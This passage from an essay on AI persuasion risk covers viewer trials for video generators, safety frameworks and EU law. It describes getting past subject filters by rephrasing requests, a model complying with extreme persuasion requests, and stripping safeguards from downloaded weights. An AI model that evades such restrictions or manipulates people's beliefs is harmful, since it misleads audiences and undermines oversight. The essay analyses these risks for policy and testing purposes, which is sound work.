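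With the high values from the forecast (50%, 75% and 90%), the effect of concern is 1 ÷ 0.34, or about three points. With the middle values (10%, 15% and 30%), it is 222 points, which is more than the whole scale, so no single film could have that large an effect. A cautious developer would use the high values, because it can't control how much a campaign spends on showing a film. A limit of 2.5 points leaves a small margin below the three-point effect.

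The limit should depend on the subject. A slight rise in hostility towards refugees could contribute to violence, while a similar shift in opinion on a traffic charge does little harm. Petition signatures and lasting distress need separate limits because attitude ratings can miss both. The most persuasive films from the search, which shifted support by 10.6 points in the invented results, also need separate limits.

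The developer also has to choose what to compare the generated films with. They shifted support by 7 points per viewing, half a point less than the human-made films, so they add nothing to the effect of each viewing. Price matters too, because it affects how many films get made. If ten campaigns can afford a film where only one could before, and each film reaches the same number of new viewers, the combined effect is more than nine times as large (10 × 7 points against 7.5). Films on opposite sides would partly offset each other, but a developer that looks only at the effect per viewing will miss the increase in the number of films.

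### An action for each result

The developer can write its response to each result into the preregistered plan, next to the effect of concern.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval is below the effect of concern, for typical films and the best ones | Release, and test again after major updates |
| The interval includes the effect of concern | Test more viewers or films before a wide release |
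| Only films on certain subjects, or showing real people, exceed it | Restrict those requests, then retest |
| Unlabelled films exceed it but labelled ones don't | Release with that label |
| The effect grows with repeated use, or users become attached to a character | Open access in stages, with limits on use |
| The films exceed it whatever the developer changes | Delay the release |

In the congestion-charge results, the label reduces a seven-point effect to six, so the developer couldn't rely on it.

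Restricting subjects is difficult because a request doesn't have to name the subject. A generator that refuses to make "a film against the congestion charge" may still make one about a nurse who can't afford the drive to work. The retest should therefore include people who try to get round the restriction. If a filter blocks 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one film.

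Developers can restrict depictions of real people to those who consent. Google, for example, lets users of its video generator decide who can create with their avatar and when. Developers can also delay one feature instead of the whole product, as Google did when it launched Gemini Omni Flash without speech editing.

Another option is to restrict falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories. The same rule may be less effective for video, because a film's images can mislead even when its script is accurate.

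### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under version 3.1, dated April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches harmful manipulation level 1 if it has "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". It must be able to do this "in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and this must reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

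The definition refers to interactions, so it fits a chatbot or a talking avatar better than a finished video. People who watch a campaign worker's clip never interact with the generator. Severe harm is also a much higher bar than a 2.5-point shift in opinion. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

Each critical level has a lower *alert threshold*. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. If it does, Google releases it only after an internal governance body has reviewed a *safety case*, a structured argument that the precautions are sufficient, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The body can consider the size of the release and whether other companies' models are equally capable and less protected.

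Developers can reasonably consider what other models already offer, because withholding a product prevents little harm if people can get the same thing elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, persuasive power could rise across the industry even though no single release appears to add much risk.

The framework also allows small releases to trusted testers before a full assessment, if the governance body accepts the risk. A developer could use that period to run a viewer trial.

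### The results for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 people in Britain. 421 of them chatted with a model that was told to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use, while the other 189 read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached level 1 and was not near the alert threshold.

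The comparison between the two models does not rule out a real increase, because even with 421 people per model, a trial can reliably detect only gaps of about ten percentage points or more between two shares near 50%.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a highest odds ratio for belief change of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. If 30% of the comparison group, who read cards, changed their belief, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 61% of those who chatted with the model did. Neither the framework nor the model card gives a figure for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close 3.6 is to it.

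The odds ratio also depends on how persuasive the cards are. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, it was highest in finance, where the cards persuaded few people. A developer that used a fixed odds ratio as its limit could pass a model by writing more persuasive cards. Reporting the share of people in each group who changed their belief would show this.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent external testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

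### How other developers treat persuasion

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction from Google. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four risk categories that could hold back a release, but the April 2025 revision removed it. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures can catch a propagandist who breaks the rules, but they don't require anyone to test how persuasive a model is before release.

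One of the closest precedents for a viewer trial is OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 Americans, done for the model's August 2024 system card. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips on opinions, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, hardly any effect remained. The model is now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current voices, but the test shows that a developer can measure an audience's response before a launch and publish the result.

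Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold, saying that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion.

xAI tests for manipulation without human participants. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reports results from MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword. The attacker can't use the word itself, and loses if the defender guesses it or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did badly at a particularly simple test.

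That conclusion is weak. Tricking a small model into saying a word is very different from changing a person's opinion of a policy, and a persuasive speaker may be poor at word games. The newer model's lower score also suggests that scores in the game don't rise with general ability. Results from MakeMeSay would be more informative if xAI showed that models with higher scores also shift people's attitudes more.

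### Reports on video and world generators

No leading developer seems to have published a trial measuring how far its video or world generator shifts viewers' attitudes. The published tests mostly concern what the generators will produce. OpenAI's September 2025 system card for Sora 2 reports how reliably the safeguards blocked prohibited videos, including political persuasion. For Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind describes evaluations and *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output, and the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* refers to a policy against using the model for misinformation. The published checks on Genie 4 also concerned harmful content.

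The phrase "human evaluation" in these documents can be misleading. For its audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) uses it to mean that specialist teams check whether outputs comply with safety policies. Nobody measures whether the outputs change the specialists' attitudes.

Developers may also apply a text model's result to a product in another medium. In its *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, Google DeepMind relies on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it describes as its most generally capable model at the time. This is reasonable for live translation, where the speaker supplies the message, but would be much less so for a talking character with its own goal. In the experiment with the beluga whale and the celebrity likenesses, talking avatars changed people's shopping choices, while a text chatbot had almost no effect.

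Google's framework gives the company a way to close this gap. When staff decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, they consider, among other things, its *modality*, meaning the kind of material it takes in or produces. They could run a new trial on people whenever a version adds video, a voice or an explorable world.

### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35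 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions virtual reality as a technology that could make manipulation easier because it gives more control over what a person sees and hears. The recital does not treat ordinary lawful advertising as harmful manipulation in itself. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 likewise separate manipulation from lawful persuasion that is open about its purpose and respects people's ability to decide.

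A viewer trial could supply part of the evidence in an Article 5 case. Comparing viewers with a control group can show that a film changed what people chose to do, which is hard to prove from the film alone. But a seven-point shift in support for a congestion charge would not be enough to prove a violation. A regulator would also have to show that the film used a prohibited technique, impaired viewers' ability to decide, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

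The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's guidance treats large text-to-video models as potentially general-purpose. The strictest duties apply only to models with *systemic risk*, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A video generator trained with less computation could be very persuasive and still not be subject to these duties, unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

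Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The definition of harmful manipulation is broad enough to include influence on large populations through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signatories must evaluate their models with suitable methods and send a report to the EU's AI Office before release. The code lists studies with human participants as a possible method, but it also lists benchmarks, simulations and red teaming.

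None of these rules therefore requires a viewer trial. A signatory might find it hard to assess an immersive product's manipulation well without one, but the AI Office would have to insist on a trial case by case. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, a requirement originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They can comply without knowing whether the disclosure changes anyone's reaction.

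### Emotionally engaging AI elsewhere

Rules outside Europe have concentrated on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

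In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and security assessments for services with more than a million registered users. These rules deal with attachment and self-harm more directly than EU law does. But an operator could remind users to take a break every three hours and still never learn whether its characters change their politics or whether the reminders reduce attachment, questions that a controlled trial could answer.

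### Should the law require viewer trials?

The argument for a legal requirement starts from Jordan and colleagues' finding that people are poor judges of how their own views have changed. A regulator that relied on complaints would probably hear about frightening or offensive videos, but not about a pleasant thriller that made viewers slightly more hostile to a minority.

Developers also have a reason not to look for attitude-shifting effects. A developer that runs its own voluntary test chooses the issues, the films, the comparison group and the threshold, and can withhold the results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised to governments. Google has since published much more about manipulation, but a company that publishes voluntarily can stop. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some precautions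 have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, which is an argument for a common rule.

A large company could easily afford to run these trials. The five-group trial with 2,000 people in each group needs 10,000 participants, whose pay comes to £15,000 at £9 an hour for a ten-minute session. Repeating the trial in ten languages after each of five updates a year would raise that to £750,000 a year, before the cost of staff, software and the time lost before launch. A university group or a small studio couldn't afford this, so a rule requiring the trials would need to exempt small developers or apply only above a certain number of users.

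Free expression is a more serious objection. Documentaries, novels and campaign speeches are supposed to change minds, and nobody has to test them first. If a government could block a tool because its films were too convincing, it could also suppress films that convinced people the government was wrong. In the United States, such a rule would probably face a First Amendment challenge, since courts are especially suspicious of restrictions imposed before anyone has spoken. A requirement to measure and disclose a tool's persuasive effect would be easier to defend than a limit on that effect, though companies might challenge the requirement too.

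A cap on the number of points by which a generator could shift beliefs would also penalise useful persuasion. Costello and colleagues found that models could talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. Under such a cap, a film that corrected a dangerous medical myth could fail while weak propaganda passed. Regulators could avoid this by setting limits for particular harms, such as false beliefs about vaccines or hostility towards a minority, but they would then have to decide which beliefs are false and which attitudes are harmful, which is fairly easy for a fabricated crime but much harder for immigration policy.

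Publishing the results could also help propagandists. A full report might include the prompts that produced the most persuasive films and show which audiences those films moved most. Testers can publish the effects, sample sizes and methods, and give the prompts and films only to vetted researchers. Keeping the films private makes the results harder to check, so at least one outside group should be able to repeat the analysis with the original material.

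On balance, the case for requiring the largest developers to measure and disclose their products' persuasive power is stronger than the case for a legal limit on it. The costs of measurement and disclosure are modest, and without a trial no one knows how persuasive the products are. Setting a legal limit would require reliably predicting real-world harm from laboratory effects, and such predictions are still very uncertain.

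Developers that publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, need a stricter test than those that run it on their own servers. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the trial should measure how much attitudes shift after people watch films the model made without them. The developer also can't take the model back, so it can't count on staged access or a later correction.

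### Who should run the trial

The developer, a government institute and an independent laboratory would each be better at some parts of the work.

| Tester | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Early access, knowledge of the system, ability to remove safeguards for the test | Wants to launch; can choose a lenient comparison or withhold the result |
| Government institute | Public funding; possible legal power to demand access | May avoid issues that embarrass the government, or learn how to persuade its own citizens |
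| Independent laboratory | No product to sell; can publish criticism | Often gets access only after release; may depend on developers for funding |

Two outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro show how much the choice of tester can matter. Before the launch, external evaluators working with Google sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and threats to democracy, and Google DeepMind reported a low rate of overtly harmful responses. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the same model complied with almost any persuasion request in their evaluation, without any special tricks. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics.

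The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different prompts and definitions of harm. But someone who had read only Google's account would have been more reassured than the later test justified. Both tests measured what the model would write, not its effect on people.

Government institutes have shown they can measure that effect. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, helped run the contests between AI and expert persuaders. An institute that tested political films would need protection from ministers, such as an outside board that chooses the issues and includes members from opposing parties.

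Splitting the work would use each tester's strengths. The developer would help with elicitation, since it knows how to get the best films from its generator. An independent laboratory would sample the films, recruit the viewers and analyse the results. A government institute or regulator would approve the effect of concern before the trial and check that the laboratory had full access. The developer could pay for the trial through a common fund, so that the laboratory's next contract wouldn't depend on a favourable result. The developer should have no right to stop the trial early or keep the findings private.
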